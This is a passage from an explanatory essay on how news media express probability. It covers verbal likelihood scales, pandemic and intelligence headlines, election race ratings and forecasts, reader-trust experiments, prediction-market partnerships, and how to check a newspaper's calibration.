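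Painter recommended more training in numbers and probabilities, more graphics, and more space in online articles to explain how scientists quantify uncertainty. The experiments with readers cast some doubt on the last idea, because most people don't follow a link to a definition. He also pointed out that specialist reporters were disappearing while the subjects were getting harder. A general reporter with an hour to cover a climate report will probably read the first line of the press release but not the last paragraph.

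*Manufacturing uncertainty* (Donald, 2014) describes how Adriana Bailey and colleagues at the University of Colorado studied coverage of the IPCC's 2001 and 2007 reports in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *El País* and *El Mundo*. In the American papers, the use of "likely" and the use of numerical ranges both more than tripled between the two reports. At first, this seems to show a scale catching on.

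This probably shows that journalists were quoting the IPCC more closely, but a reporter can copy "likely" from a summary without adopting the IPCC's definition or telling readers that it means at least 66%. The researchers also counted 1,193 hedging terms, including "speculative" and "disagreement". Hedging became more common in *The New York Times* and *El Mundo* and held steady in the other two papers, although the IPCC had become more certain that humans were warming the climate. Readers therefore saw the IPCC's "likely" among dozens of undefined words that expressed doubt, and had no way to tell which words were defined.

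All of this coverage is more than ten years old and concerns a single organisation. During the pandemic, journalists had to handle two other official vocabularies.

### A "realistic possibility" of a deadlier virus

On 22 January 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, said there was some evidence that a new coronavirus variant, first found in London and the south-east of England, might be deadlier as well as more infectious. NERVTAG, the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, had written the day before that there was "a realistic possibility" of a higher risk of death. On the British yardstick that phrase means about 40% to just under 50%, so by that reading the advisers thought it slightly more likely than not that the variant was no deadlier.

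The BBC's headline was that the variant "may be more deadly". Replacing "realistic possibility" with the vaguer-looking "may" probably brought the average reader closer to the official meaning. In Kucharski's data, the median answer for "may happen" was 40%, at the bottom of the official band for "realistic possibility", while answers for "realistic possibility" itself were spread across the scale. The headline writer was lucky, though, and readers also disagree a good deal about what "may" means.

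The percentage that did reach the public was an estimate of how much deadlier the new variant might be. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, explained that of 1,000 infected men in their sixties, about 10 would be expected to die with the original virus and 13 or 14 with the new variant. News outlets reported this as "30% more deadly". That figure depended on the early data being right, and the advisers had expressed the chance of that only in words. Somebody who remembered "30%" and "possibility" the next day could easily have concluded that there was a 30% chance that the variant was deadlier.

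Three weeks later the advisers changed "a realistic possibility" to "likely", which the yardstick defines as about 55–75%. The estimate may have risen by only a few points or by as many as 35. Without the yardstick, a reader could not be sure it had risen at all, because many people think "realistic possibility" means more than 50%. Later studies found that the variant was deadlier.

Another British headline from that year contained a worse error. In July 2021 the government published a paper in which scientific advisers imagined how the virus might evolve. One scenario was a variant that caused severe disease in more people. The paper mentioned two related viruses, SARS and MERS, as examples of such severity. They had killed about 10% and 35% of known patients, respectively. The advisers called an increase in severity "a realistic possibility". News outlets reported that a future variant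 could kill one in three people.

"Realistic possibility" referred to the virus becoming more severe, and the one-in-three death rate came from the worse of two examples. A virus slightly more severe than the existing one would have fulfilled the official judgement, even if it were far less deadly than MERS. Printing a band after the phrase would have added to the confusion, since readers would have seen a 40–50% chance attached to the death of a third of all patients. Such numbers help readers only if the reporter has first worked out which event they describe.

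### "Low confidence" about the origin of Covid-19

American intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. In August 2021 ODNI published a summary of their views. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint estimates, favoured the animal explanation with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. The others could not decide.

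American intelligence estimates use "low confidence" when the information is scant, doubtful or fragmentary, or when analysts have serious concerns about the sources. An agency can therefore think a laboratory accident is more likely than not while recognizing that one good document might change its mind.

In February 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Department of Energy had changed its view on the origin of Covid-19. The paper called a lab leak the "most likely" origin in its headline and explained in the article that the department held this view with low confidence. Both statements were correct, but many people see only the headline, which also omitted that several other agencies still leaned the other way on equally weak evidence.

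"Most likely" ranks explanations without giving the chance of any of them. If three possible origins had chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, the first would be the most likely but would still probably be wrong. On the American scale "likely" means 55–80%, so a reporter who shortened "most likely" to "likely" would make a stronger claim.

In January 2025, a CIA spokesperson announced that the agency assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of Covid-19 was more likely than a natural one. *The New York Times* said in its headline that the agency now favoured the lab leak theory. The Associated Press headline included both the CIA's view that a laboratory was the most likely origin and its low confidence in that finding.

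The CIA's sentence combined a confidence level with a judgement of likelihood, which ODNI forbids in analysts' reports. Combining them may work better for journalists, because anyone who quoted this announcement without the confidence level had to remove it deliberately. A newspaper might do better still with a sentence like "The CIA thinks a laboratory accident is more likely, but says its evidence is weak", which also avoids the term "low confidence".

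### Race ratings

Journalists have made one verbal scale of their own, the race ratings used in American elections. Analysts label each contest according to how safe it looks for one party, and newspapers and broadcasters reprint the ratings throughout the campaign. The best-known come from *The Cook Political Report*, *Inside Elections* and *Sabato's Crystal Ball*, which the University of Virginia publishes. Each publication defines its own labels, and *Inside Elections* puts "tilt" between "toss-up" and "lean".

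*The Cook Political Report* defines its labels by how competitive a race is and attaches no numbers to them. The statistics website FiveThirtyEight used the same four labels in its forecasts for Congress and gave each one a range of probabilities, as the table shows. ABC News closed the site in March 2025.

| Label | Cook's definition, in brief | FiveThirtyEight's band for the favourite | American intelligence term |
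|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | either party has a good chance | under 60% | "roughly even chance", then "likely" from 55% |
| Lean | competitive, but one party has an advantage | 60% to under 75% | "likely" |
| Likely | not competitive yet, but could become so | 75% to under 95% | "likely", then "very likely" from 80% |
| Solid | not competitive and not expected to become so | 95% or more | "almost certain" |

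FiveThirtyEight is the only example of a news organisation that published a set of probability words with numbers attached and used it every day. The set covered only elections. This was possible because a statistical model produced a percentage for every race, so nobody had to decide by feel whether 74% was a "lean". Journalists have no such model for most other news stories.

The labels also clash with the official scales. A candidate with a 70% chance is "likely" to win on all five of those scales, but on FiveThirtyEight's the race only "leans" toward that candidate. A newspaper that adopted the American intelligence bands and kept reprinting race ratings would use "likely" in two senses, possibly in the same article.

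### How often the ratings have been right

Favourites usually win, even in a bad year for analysts such as 2020. In its final ratings that year, *The Cook Political Report* rated 62 seats in the House of Representatives as leaning or likely to go to one party. The favoured party won 55 of them, or 89%. The ratings had favoured the Democrats in all seven of the others.

Republicans won all 27 toss-ups. If each race had been an independent coin toss, one party or the other would have won all 27 about once in 67 million elections. The races were not independent, because polls had underestimated Republicans across the country and the same error decided many close seats at once. The toss-ups also all went one way in 2024, when Donald Trump won the seven states that Cook had rated as toss-ups in the presidential election.

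*Sabato's Crystal Ball* leaves no toss-ups in its final presidential forecast, which makes its mistakes easy to count. The electoral votes below are the Democratic candidate's, counted by states won.

| Year | Forecast | Result | States wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 322 | 232 | 5 |
| 2020 | 321 | 306 | 1 |
| 2024 | 276 | 226 | 4 |

The forecasters got 140 of 150 states right, which is less impressive than it sounds because most states are never in doubt. Trump won all ten states they got wrong, most of which they had labelled "leans".

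It is hard to say how often "lean" is right, because the hundreds of races given that label over the years come from only a handful of elections, and the errors within one election tend to go in the same direction. The label can look almost perfect in one election and poor in the next, even if the analysts' skill hasn't changed. An editor checking whether events the paper called "likely" happened as often as its numerical range implied would have the same problem with any group of linked forecasts, such as twenty predictions about one war.

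Even so, race ratings show that readers and journalists can use a small set of fixed labels. Political reporters know that "likely" is stronger than "lean", and they don't swap the labels to avoid repetition. But the ratings have advantages that "likely" lacks in the middle of an ordinary news story. They have had decades to become familiar, they always appear in the same kind of list, and the people who read them most closely care a great deal about the subject.

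### Has any newspaper adopted a full scale?

No general newspaper or magazine appears to have published a full verbal probability scale for its own reporting. But weather pages reprint forecasters' terms, politics pages reprint race ratings, and some outlets print election percentages or market odds without tying them to words.

Advice to journalists tends to focus on the individual writer. The Open Notebook's *Fat Chance* (2021), a guide to writing about probability, quotes the science journalist Tara Haelle, who says that people are far more comfortable with a definite yes or no than with anything in between. Science writers therefore have to coax readers away from those extremes. Better training would help, but two well-trained reporters on the same paper can still mean different things by "likely".

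A blogger at Econlib (2017) passed on a more modest idea from his son Tristan. Since analysts won't agree on a standard soon, every serious book, and perhaps every article, could open with a glossary of what its author means by such words. In the blogger's own glossary, "highly likely" meant more than 80%, "probable" more than 60%, "likely" more than 51%, "toss-up" 45–55% and "possible" 1–35%.

Even this short list differs from the official scales. "Probable" is stronger than "likely", though Kent and his American successors treat them as synonyms, and a 53% chance can be both "likely" and a "toss-up". These differences don't matter much in a book, where readers have several hundred pages to get used to one author. But a newspaper may print thirty bylines a day, and if each reporter defined the words differently, subscribers would have to check the byline to know what "likely" meant.

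## Would plain numbers serve readers better?

Newspapers could print a number instead of a word like "likely". If a reporter writes "There is a 70% chance that the strike will go ahead", readers don't have to know which definition of "likely" the paper follows. They might not miss the words much. When psychologists tested NATO's scale, readers understood a forecast as well from the numerical range alone as from the word and range together.

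Numbers also allow calculations, as Teigen points out. If there is a 70% chance of a rail strike and a 50% chance of a bus strike, and the two are unrelated, a commuter can work out that the chance of both is 35%, which would be impossible with "likely" and "about even". Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people tend to average percentages, so that 60% from each of two forecasters remains 60%, but treat a second "likely" as further evidence and conclude "very likely". Readers are therefore less likely to count the same evidence twice when forecasts are given as percentages.

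However, somebody has to estimate the number, and Teigen notes that people's intuitive percentages are poorly calibrated and usually overconfident. Writing "90%" instead of "very likely" makes a reporter's hunch easier to understand but no more likely to be right.

### Who wants words and who wants numbers?

People seem to prefer giving probabilities in words and receiving them in numbers. Psychologists call this the communication mode preference paradox, after a 1990 paper by Ido Erev and Brent Cohen. If the same is true of newspapers, reporters prefer to write "likely" for readers who would rather see "70%".

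The evidence is better for the readers' half of the paradox, their preference for numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review of research published up to September 2020, found 12 samples of lay people asked whether they preferred words or numbers. In 10 of them, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words. That result supports "likely (70%)" as much as "70%", because it counts people who wanted both. It also comes from medicine, where the numbers often rest on trials with thousands of patients.

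Another medical experiment, from 2004, found that people trusted a doctor more when he or she stated a risk in numbers. Jenkins, Harris and Lark mention in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* that the effect was smaller among people who were worse with numbers. A newspaper with a broad readership should expect numbers to help some readers less than others.

It is less certain that writers prefer words. Juanchich and Sirota (2020), in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, argue that earlier research used a range of methods and never gave a clear answer. Someone who says on a questionnaire that they prefer words may still write "20%" in an email when they have the figure. Reporters' supposed preference for words is therefore a weak reason to reject numbers.

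### From vote share to chance of winning

Elections provide the best evidence of what the public does with published probabilities. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that cable news mentioned the candidates' chances of winning about 16 times a day during the last three months of the 2016 American campaign.

These percentages look like poll results but behave very differently. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get a share *m* of the vote, with a standard error *s*, which measures how far the forecast typically misses. The chance of winning a two-way race is then

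P(win) = Φ((*m* − 50) / *s*)

where Φ gives the share of a normal (bell-shaped) curve that lies below a given point. The margin of error that newspapers print is about twice the standard error. The table applies the formula to a candidate who is expected to get 52%.

| Margin of error | Standard error | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | 1 | 98% |
| ±4 points | 2 | 84% |
| ±8 points | 4 | 69% |

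A small lead in vote share can mean a high probability of winning, but that probability depends heavily on the margin of error. Westwood and colleagues cite research showing that polls' true error is often about twice what pollsters report. A forecaster who trusted a reported margin of ±4 points would publish 84% when the evidence supported only 69%. Westwood and colleagues blame this kind of mistake for the many forecasts that put Hillary Clinton's chances above 90% in 2016.

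Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight and helped popularise such forecasts, also had doubts after that election. Washington Monthly quotes him as writing that numbers "might not be intuitive" as a way to express uncertainty, because people associate them with precision.

### What readers make of an 87% chance

Westwood and colleagues tested how people read the two kinds of figure. They asked 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel to read about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared most of the participant's views. Some participants saw the candidate's projected share of the vote, from 45% to 55%, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, from 13% to 87%, and some saw both. Everybody then estimated the candidate's vote share and chance of winning. The table gives the average estimates for the most favourable forecast, where the right answers were 55% and 87%.

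| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Likelihood of victory they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide. Of those who saw only a probability, 8.6% mixed up the two measures and gave a vote share within one point of that probability. This confusion can't explain most of the effect, because if 8.6% of the people in the bottom row had answered 87%, the rest must still have expected about 62.5% of the vote on average.

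The researchers also report that 38% of all participants gave the same number for vote share and likelihood. That figure overstates the confusion, because 17% of participants answered 50% to both questions, which is reasonable when a race is close. Showing people both figures helped a little. In that group, 34% gave identical answers, compared with 40% in the other groups.

But the table also shows that people who saw the probability judged the likelihood of victory better than people who saw only the vote share. Their estimates were 17 points too low, which is still poor, compared with 27 points too low for the other group. A newspaper should therefore print the vote share if it wants readers to know how close the count will be, and the probability if it wants them to know how surprised to be if the favourite loses.

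Most news stories have no equivalent of the vote share. A central bank either cuts rates in March or doesn't, and readers are unlikely to mistake a 70% chance of a cut for the size of the cut. The mix-up is a danger mainly when the outcome is itself a percentage, as in elections and referendums.

### Do forecasts keep voters at home?

Clinton complained after her defeat that people had kept hearing about her "88% chance to win". Westwood and colleagues therefore tested whether such numbers reduce turnout. In their survey, about 93% of people in every group said they would vote. But saying so takes less effort than voting, so the researchers built a game in which voting cost money.

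The 1,171 players each started with $15 and played five rounds. In each round, the computer put them in one of two teams. A player could pay $1 to vote, which raised the team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of victory, which the researchers had drawn at random.

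Players voted less often as the probability moved away from 50%. When it was 20 points from 50%, as with a 70% chance, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points, it fell by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The projected vote share had no detectable effect. Telling players that their group was larger or smaller made no difference either, so they were probably not calculating the chance of casting the deciding vote. They seem to have made a rougher judgment about whether either side could still win.

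Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Wisconsin by 0.8, so even a much smaller effect could have mattered. But the experiment found no difference between players whose team was ahead and players whose team was behind. If both sides stay home in equal proportion, the winner doesn't change. To argue that forecasts hurt Clinton, Westwood and colleagues point instead to the left-leaning audiences of forecasting websites and to Democrats' unusual confidence in 2016.

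### The criticism

Silver publicly attacked the study, arguing that its participants were underconfident, not overconfident, because they read an 87% chance as something lower, and that this contradicted the researchers' hypothesis. He is right about the likelihood of victory, which participants put at 70% on average. But the same people expected a far bigger win than the forecast implied, so he is wrong if he means that the forecasts had no exaggerating effect. Voters who expect a landslide may well stay at home even if they think victory is less likely than the forecast says.

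Oleg Urminsky and Luxi Shen, who ran similar experiments, agreed that a forecast's format changes what people believe. In one experiment, people who saw 2016 forecasts of Clinton's chance of winning expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, though her forecast share was 52.6%. But they found no statistically significant effect on whether people intended to vote, even after combining four studies with 854 participants. They also pointed out that the misunderstanding is smallest in close races, where a few lost votes would matter most, and grows as races become more lopsided.

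Neither side has settled whether forecasts affect turnout. A sample of 854 people is too small to rule out an effect of two or three points, especially on a question to which nearly everybody answers yes. The game measured behaviour, but a five-round contest among strangers for $1 stakes leaves out most of the reasons people vote, such as duty, habit and being offered a lift. Nobody has randomly assigned real voters to see or not see a forecast and then checked who voted.

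Turnout is also a problem only in elections, because readers can't affect whether a volcano erupts and few can affect an interest rate. An editor could reasonably print percentages for most subjects and treat the last week of a campaign differently.

### Do readers trust a source that admits uncertainty?

Some journalists fear that reporting an honest range will make them or their sources look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

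In the online experiments, people read short texts about unemployment, tigers in India, global temperature or migration. Some saw a single figure. Others also saw a range, as in a text that said unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a "range between 17,000 and 215,000". A third group saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty about it and that it could be higher or lower. The table shows how each addition changed trust across the four experiments, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

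| Addition | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence admitting uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and barely reduced their trust in the source. The vague sentence reduced both more. In the migration experiment, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but the range didn't affect them differently from anyone else.

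How the range is written may also matter. In the experiment on unemployment, "116,000 (±99,000)" significantly reduced trust in the number, but "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", which is the same range, did not. This difference did not appear in the migration experiment. The word "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, but only because almost no readers took it as a sign that the figure was uncertain.

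In the field test, on 15 October 2019, the BBC website showed each visitor one of three versions, chosen at random, of a story about the labour market. In the first, unemployment had risen to 3.9%; in the second, to "an estimated 3.9%"; and in the third, to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". A short survey linked below the first paragraph drew 1,531 participants. Those who saw the range rated the figure a quarter of a point less certain, on a seven-point scale, than those who saw 3.9% alone. The two groups did not differ detectably in their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

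This is one of the few experiments on the subject to use readers of a real news site. But only one number in the article had a range, and people who stop to answer a survey about unemployment statistics may view them more favourably than most readers do. The respondents rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7.

More importantly, these statistics described the present. The unemployment rate already had a true value, even if nobody knew it exactly, while next month's strike may or may not happen. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) came closer to forecasting. In May 2020, some of its 2,309 British participants read that about 591 people a day were expected to die of Covid-19 in the coming week, and others read that 555 a day had died in the past week. Adding a range, such as 371 to 1,081 for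 the forecast, did not significantly change trust in the number or its source for either figure. The vague admission of uncertainty again reduced trust in the number.

In a larger study by the same researchers, 10,519 people in 12 countries read about the share of older patients needing hospital care. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 but did not significantly affect trust in the source. However, Kerr and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number.

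None of this research compared "a 70% chance" with "likely", but it does suggest that readers mind vagueness more than uncertainty expressed in numbers. An editor who replaces a numerical range with "although this could change" to protect the newspaper's authority probably weakens that authority.

### When the unlikely thing happens

Jenkins and colleagues asked what happens to a forecaster's reputation when an event with a 20% chance occurs, and whether the way the forecaster expressed that chance matters.

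In the first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist described the chance of the lava flowing 3.5 kilometres as "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". People rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the volcanologist seemed, both before and after learning that the lava had flowed further than 3.5 kilometres.

The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, but lost the most with "unlikely" and the least with "20% likelihood". The choice of phrase accounted for about 8% of the variation in how much credibility people withdrew and about 22% of the variation in how correct they thought the forecast had been.

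People found the volcanologist significantly less credible after a forecast of "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than after one that gave the number alone. When the number came first, with the word after it, they thought the forecast significantly more correct than when it used the word alone. Jenkins and colleagues had found something similar in earlier work on people's habit of applying "unlikely" to outcomes that have never occurred. Adding "20%" after the word did not stop this, but putting the number first nearly did. So for a newspaper considering the bracketed format, "a 20% chance (unlikely)" looks like a better order for low probabilities, although most of the research on brackets has put the word first.

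In a second experiment, with floods and forest fires, "unlikely" again did worse than a number, and "10–30% likelihood" did as well as "20%". A third experiment compared only numerical phrases and found no detectable difference between 20%, 10–30% and 15–25%. These results suggest that reporters can give a range without looking evasive afterwards.

The phrase damaged people's opinions, but it had no detectable effect on whether they would evacuate a city after the same forecast two years later or, in the second experiment, on what they would pay for home insurance.

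### Credit as well as blame

Those three experiments covered only cases where something improbable happened. Two further experiments, with 859 adults in Canada and the United States, also covered forecasts that came out as expected. A financial adviser told each participant that a share was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or put the chance at about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the second experiment). The participant followed the implied advice, then learned whether the share had gone up or down and rated the adviser. The differences below are in standard deviations.

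| Forecast | What happened | Format that left the adviser more credible | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance of a rise | It rose | Number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Low chance of a rise | It fell | Word | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| High chance of a rise | Either | No detectable difference | – | – |

The adviser who said "unlikely" therefore got more blame when the share rose and more credit when it didn't. This seems to be because "unlikely" emphasises that the share may not rise, so people hear it as advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance" leaves the advice unclear. Once the researchers allowed for how clear the advice had seemed and whether it had turned out well, the accuracy of the stated probability had almost no further connection with how credible people found the adviser.

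If the adviser's probabilities are right, surprises are rare. Using the first experiment's results, the word would lead by 0.80 in four forecasts out of five and trail by 0.96 in the other, for an average lead of about 0.45. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 0.15. These rough figures assume that people remember each outcome equally well. News readers probably don't, because a flood that an expert had called unlikely becomes the top story, while nobody reports the four that didn't happen, so the number is probably still the safer choice for a newspaper.

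Numbers give no such protection when a probable event fails to occur. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Jenkins's group, also tested "likely" events that did not happen and found that the format made no difference. The 2016 election fits this pattern. Forecasters had published percentages, not just "likely", and many people still accused them of getting it wrong.

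### Market odds arrive in the news

Since late 2025, American news organisations have had a new supply of percentages. On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a running estimate of its probability. The two largest companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, have gone looking for partners in the press. These are the main deals that had become public by September 2026:

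| News organisation | Market | What the deal involves |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Finance | Polymarket | Odds built into the site |
| CNN | Kalshi | Live data on television, online and on social media |
| CNBC | Kalshi | Odds in its coverage, including the midterm elections |
| Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* | Polymarket | Market data in its coverage |
| Associated Press | Kalshi | The agency supplies vote counts to Kalshi |

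The newsletter platform Substack has also signed up, and by April 2026 Fox was reportedly in advanced talks with Kalshi. *Time* and *Sports Illustrated* made similar arrangements with the company Galactic in 2025. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi's AP Deal Is a Credibility Win* explains that the Associated Press supplies data to Kalshi rather than receiving it, though critics sometimes count the agency among the outlets that publish odds.

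CNN's deal is the best documented. Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* describes an on-air ticker that updates in real time and covers politics, news, culture and weather. CNN agreed to use no prediction market other than Kalshi. CNN's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, presents the figures as a "chance", such as a 14% chance that the Republicans would hold the House of Representatives. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in a headline on 30 March 2026 that Polymarket bettors saw a chance of over 70% that American forces would enter Iran within a month.

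It is unclear who pays whom. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, told Axios that CNN doesn't pay for the data. Vincent writes in *The Media Needs to Dig Deeper Into the Value Claims* that Kalshi pays CNN and that CNN should disclose this on screen. The *Columbia Journalism Review* found in *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) that the terms of such deals were largely undisclosed.

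The Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, gained an entry on prediction markets in 2026. PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules for Back-to-School, Football, Midterm Elections and More* (2026) says the entry describes them as online services for betting on how events turn out. The entry also tells journalists to note that the industry and some regulators do not consider this gambling, though several states have gone to court to argue that it is. The advice PR Newswire passes on covers what the markets are, so a reporter would still have to decide whether a contract at 60 cents means "a 60% chance", "likely" or neither.

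### What a price of 60 cents means

A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% will pay 60 cents for it, because they expect it to return 70 cents on average, and someone who thinks the chance is 50% will sell at that price. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances.

The result is an average of traders' beliefs, but Vincent points out that it is weighted by wealth. Imagine nine traders with $100 each who all think a bill has a 40% chance of passing, and a tenth with $2,100 who thinks it has an 80% chance. Their plain average is 44%. In a simple model where each person's bets grow with their wealth, the price will be

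(900 × 0.40 + 2,100 × 0.80) / 3,000 = 0.68

or 68 cents. "Traders think there is a 68% chance" would then be false of all ten of them. The price may still be the better forecast, if the tenth trader got rich by being right. But it might also mean that somebody with a large fortune holds a strong opinion, and a reader can't tell which from the number.

A contract may also define the event in a way the reader doesn't expect. Rewind 93.5, an American radio station's site, reports that both companies ran into trouble over whether Cardi B's appearance in a Super Bowl halftime show counted as a performance. The problem is more serious with a headline about "forces entering Iran", because a two-hour commando raid might count under one set of rules but not another.

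The market price also isn't independent of the news. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly and wrongly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House, based on partial results. Westwood and colleagues show that the odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50% too. A newspaper that printed both numbers that evening would have seemed to have two independent sources, when both reflected the same mistake.

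A journalist's own estimate differs from a quoted market price because the journalist can explain it and answer for it later. For example, a reporter who gives a bill a 40% chance of passing can name the three senators who are wavering. If the reporter instead writes that Polymarket puts the chance at 68%, that is a fact about Polymarket, and it stays true whether or not the bill passes.

### Are the odds worth printing?

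One argument for prediction markets is that traders lose money when they are wrong, while pundits generally don't. The University of Iowa has run a small political market for more than two decades, with a $500 limit on bets, and Vincent notes that such markets have outperformed polls in forecasting some national elections. According to Fortune (2026), Kalshi says that events given a 60% chance in its markets happen nearly 60% of the time.

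Markets also produce numbers for thousands of questions that no statistical model covers, and update them within minutes. Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter on gambling, argues that they deserve a place in journalism, with caveats, as a real-time supplement to traditional forecasts. Market numbers are tempting for an editor who wants percentages but has nobody on staff who can produce them.

An editor would need more detail before relying on Kalshi's figure. Sports accounted for almost 90% of the company's trading volume in 2025, so a good overall record might be weak evidence of accuracy on elections or wars. Fortune reports that in 2026 the markets heavily favoured a candidate for governor of Wisconsin who then lost the primary. One upset doesn't prove that the markets are unreliable, but the polls had also been badly wrong in that race, which suggests that traders may have had little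 information beyond the polls.

Several forecasters object to the practice itself. G. Elliott Morris, who ran FiveThirtyEight before it closed, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) that treating market prices as true probabilities was "incredibly irresponsible". Nathaniel Rakich, a former senior editor there, said that people see 70% and round it up to 100%. CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) also reports his complaint that bettors are not a representative sample. Bettors don't have to resemble voters to predict what they will do, though, so this is a less serious fault in a market than in a poll. The magazine makes the stronger point that a reporter can examine a poll's sample and a model's assumptions, but nobody can really audit why a price is what it is.

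Corruption is another problem with prediction markets. In April 2026, American authorities arrested a soldier who had taken part in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and accused him of using classified information to win more than $400,000 by betting on the raid. On 31 August, Kalshi announced a fine and a three-year suspension for a congressional candidate who had traded on her own race. Traders can profit without inside information by thinking harder about public facts, so CJR overstates the case when it says that markets offer real insight only when somebody has such information. But the most informative prices may well come from insider trading, which is the kind newspapers should least want to encourage.

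Journalists are exposed to this too, because many contracts pay out based on what the press reports. Reiss (2026), in *We Need to Kick Prediction Market Betting Out of Journalism*, describes an Israeli reporter who received death threats for refusing to rewrite a story about an Iranian missile strike, on which $23 million of bets depended. The investigative newsroom ProPublica has barred its staff from these markets. Reiss wants other outlets to do the same and to stop citing the odds as forecasts, arguing that even accurate odds crowd out reporting on what an event would mean for people.

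That last argument applies to any prediction, in words or numbers, and most readers do want some idea of what will happen. A newspaper that uses market prices could answer several of the other objections in one sentence. It could write that traders on Kalshi were paying 14 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if the Republicans held the House, and disclose any payment it receives from the company. If its political editor thinks the true chance is nearer 30%, readers would learn more from that number and the reasons for it.

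## Would a scale make journalists' predictions more rigorous?

Readers can hold a journalist to a prediction only if they know what would count against it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has argued this for years, and he often criticises the word "may". His example is that he can confidently forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow. If they don't, his forecast wasn't wrong, because "may" also allows for "may not".

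Good Judgment, the forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, teaches the point with a story from 1961. President Kennedy had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, about a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the chiefs had agreed on a chance of about 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. When people at one of Good Judgment's workshops put a number on "fair chance", their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, about twice the chiefs' estimate.

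The chiefs had at least settled on a number before they chose their words, which many reporters never do. A scale would make reporters do this, because choosing between "likely (55–80%)" and "very likely (80–95%)" means deciding whether the event's probability is above or below 80%. This would help even if nobody checked the prediction later. Checking has a separate benefit, but it takes far more work.

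Testimony from two people with inside knowledge of intelligence agencies suggests that a scale can help writers even if readers ignore it, though testimony is weaker evidence than an experiment. Gregory Treverton chaired the National Intelligence Council, where every report carried a table of probability words. In *Writing Intelligible Intelligence* (2019), he calls the table good discipline for the writers but doubts that any of their readers in government ever looked at it. The psychologist David Mandel studied a Canadian intelligence division that recorded a number for each probability word but left the numbers out of its finished reports. He writes in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that the numbers reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean.

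Treverton also once read a forecast of a foreign election after the votes had been counted. It was so hedged that he couldn't tell whether it had been right.

### Thirty out of forty

Suppose a newspaper defines "likely" as 55–80%. In one year it calls 40 events "likely", and 30 of them happen. The hit rate is 30/40, or 75%, which is inside the band. But luck could easily have moved it by several points. If the events are independent, the standard error is

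√(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) = 0.068

or about 7 percentage points. With the usual 95% margin, the paper's long-run hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 88%. Its reporters may be using "likely" correctly, or they may be using it for events that they should call "very likely".

More predictions narrow the range, but slowly. The table assumes that three-quarters of the events keep happening.

| Events called "likely" | 95% margin | Plausible hit rate |
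|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±13 points | 62–88% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 67–83% |
| 290 | ±5 points | 70–80% |

The newspaper therefore needs about 290 predictions before it can be reasonably sure that the events it calls "likely" happen at a rate within the band. A hundred predictions are enough to show that it badly misuses the word. If only 45 of 100 "likely" events happened, the plausible range would run from 35% to just under 55%, entirely below the band.

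These figures are too optimistic, because many of the newspaper's predictions will be linked, as race ratings are. Suppose the 40 predictions come from eight running stories, five from each, and outcomes within a story have a correlation of 0.5. The 40 predictions then provide only as much information as about 13 independent ones (40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). The margin grows to 23 points either way, so the editor learns very little.

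### Predictions that nobody can score

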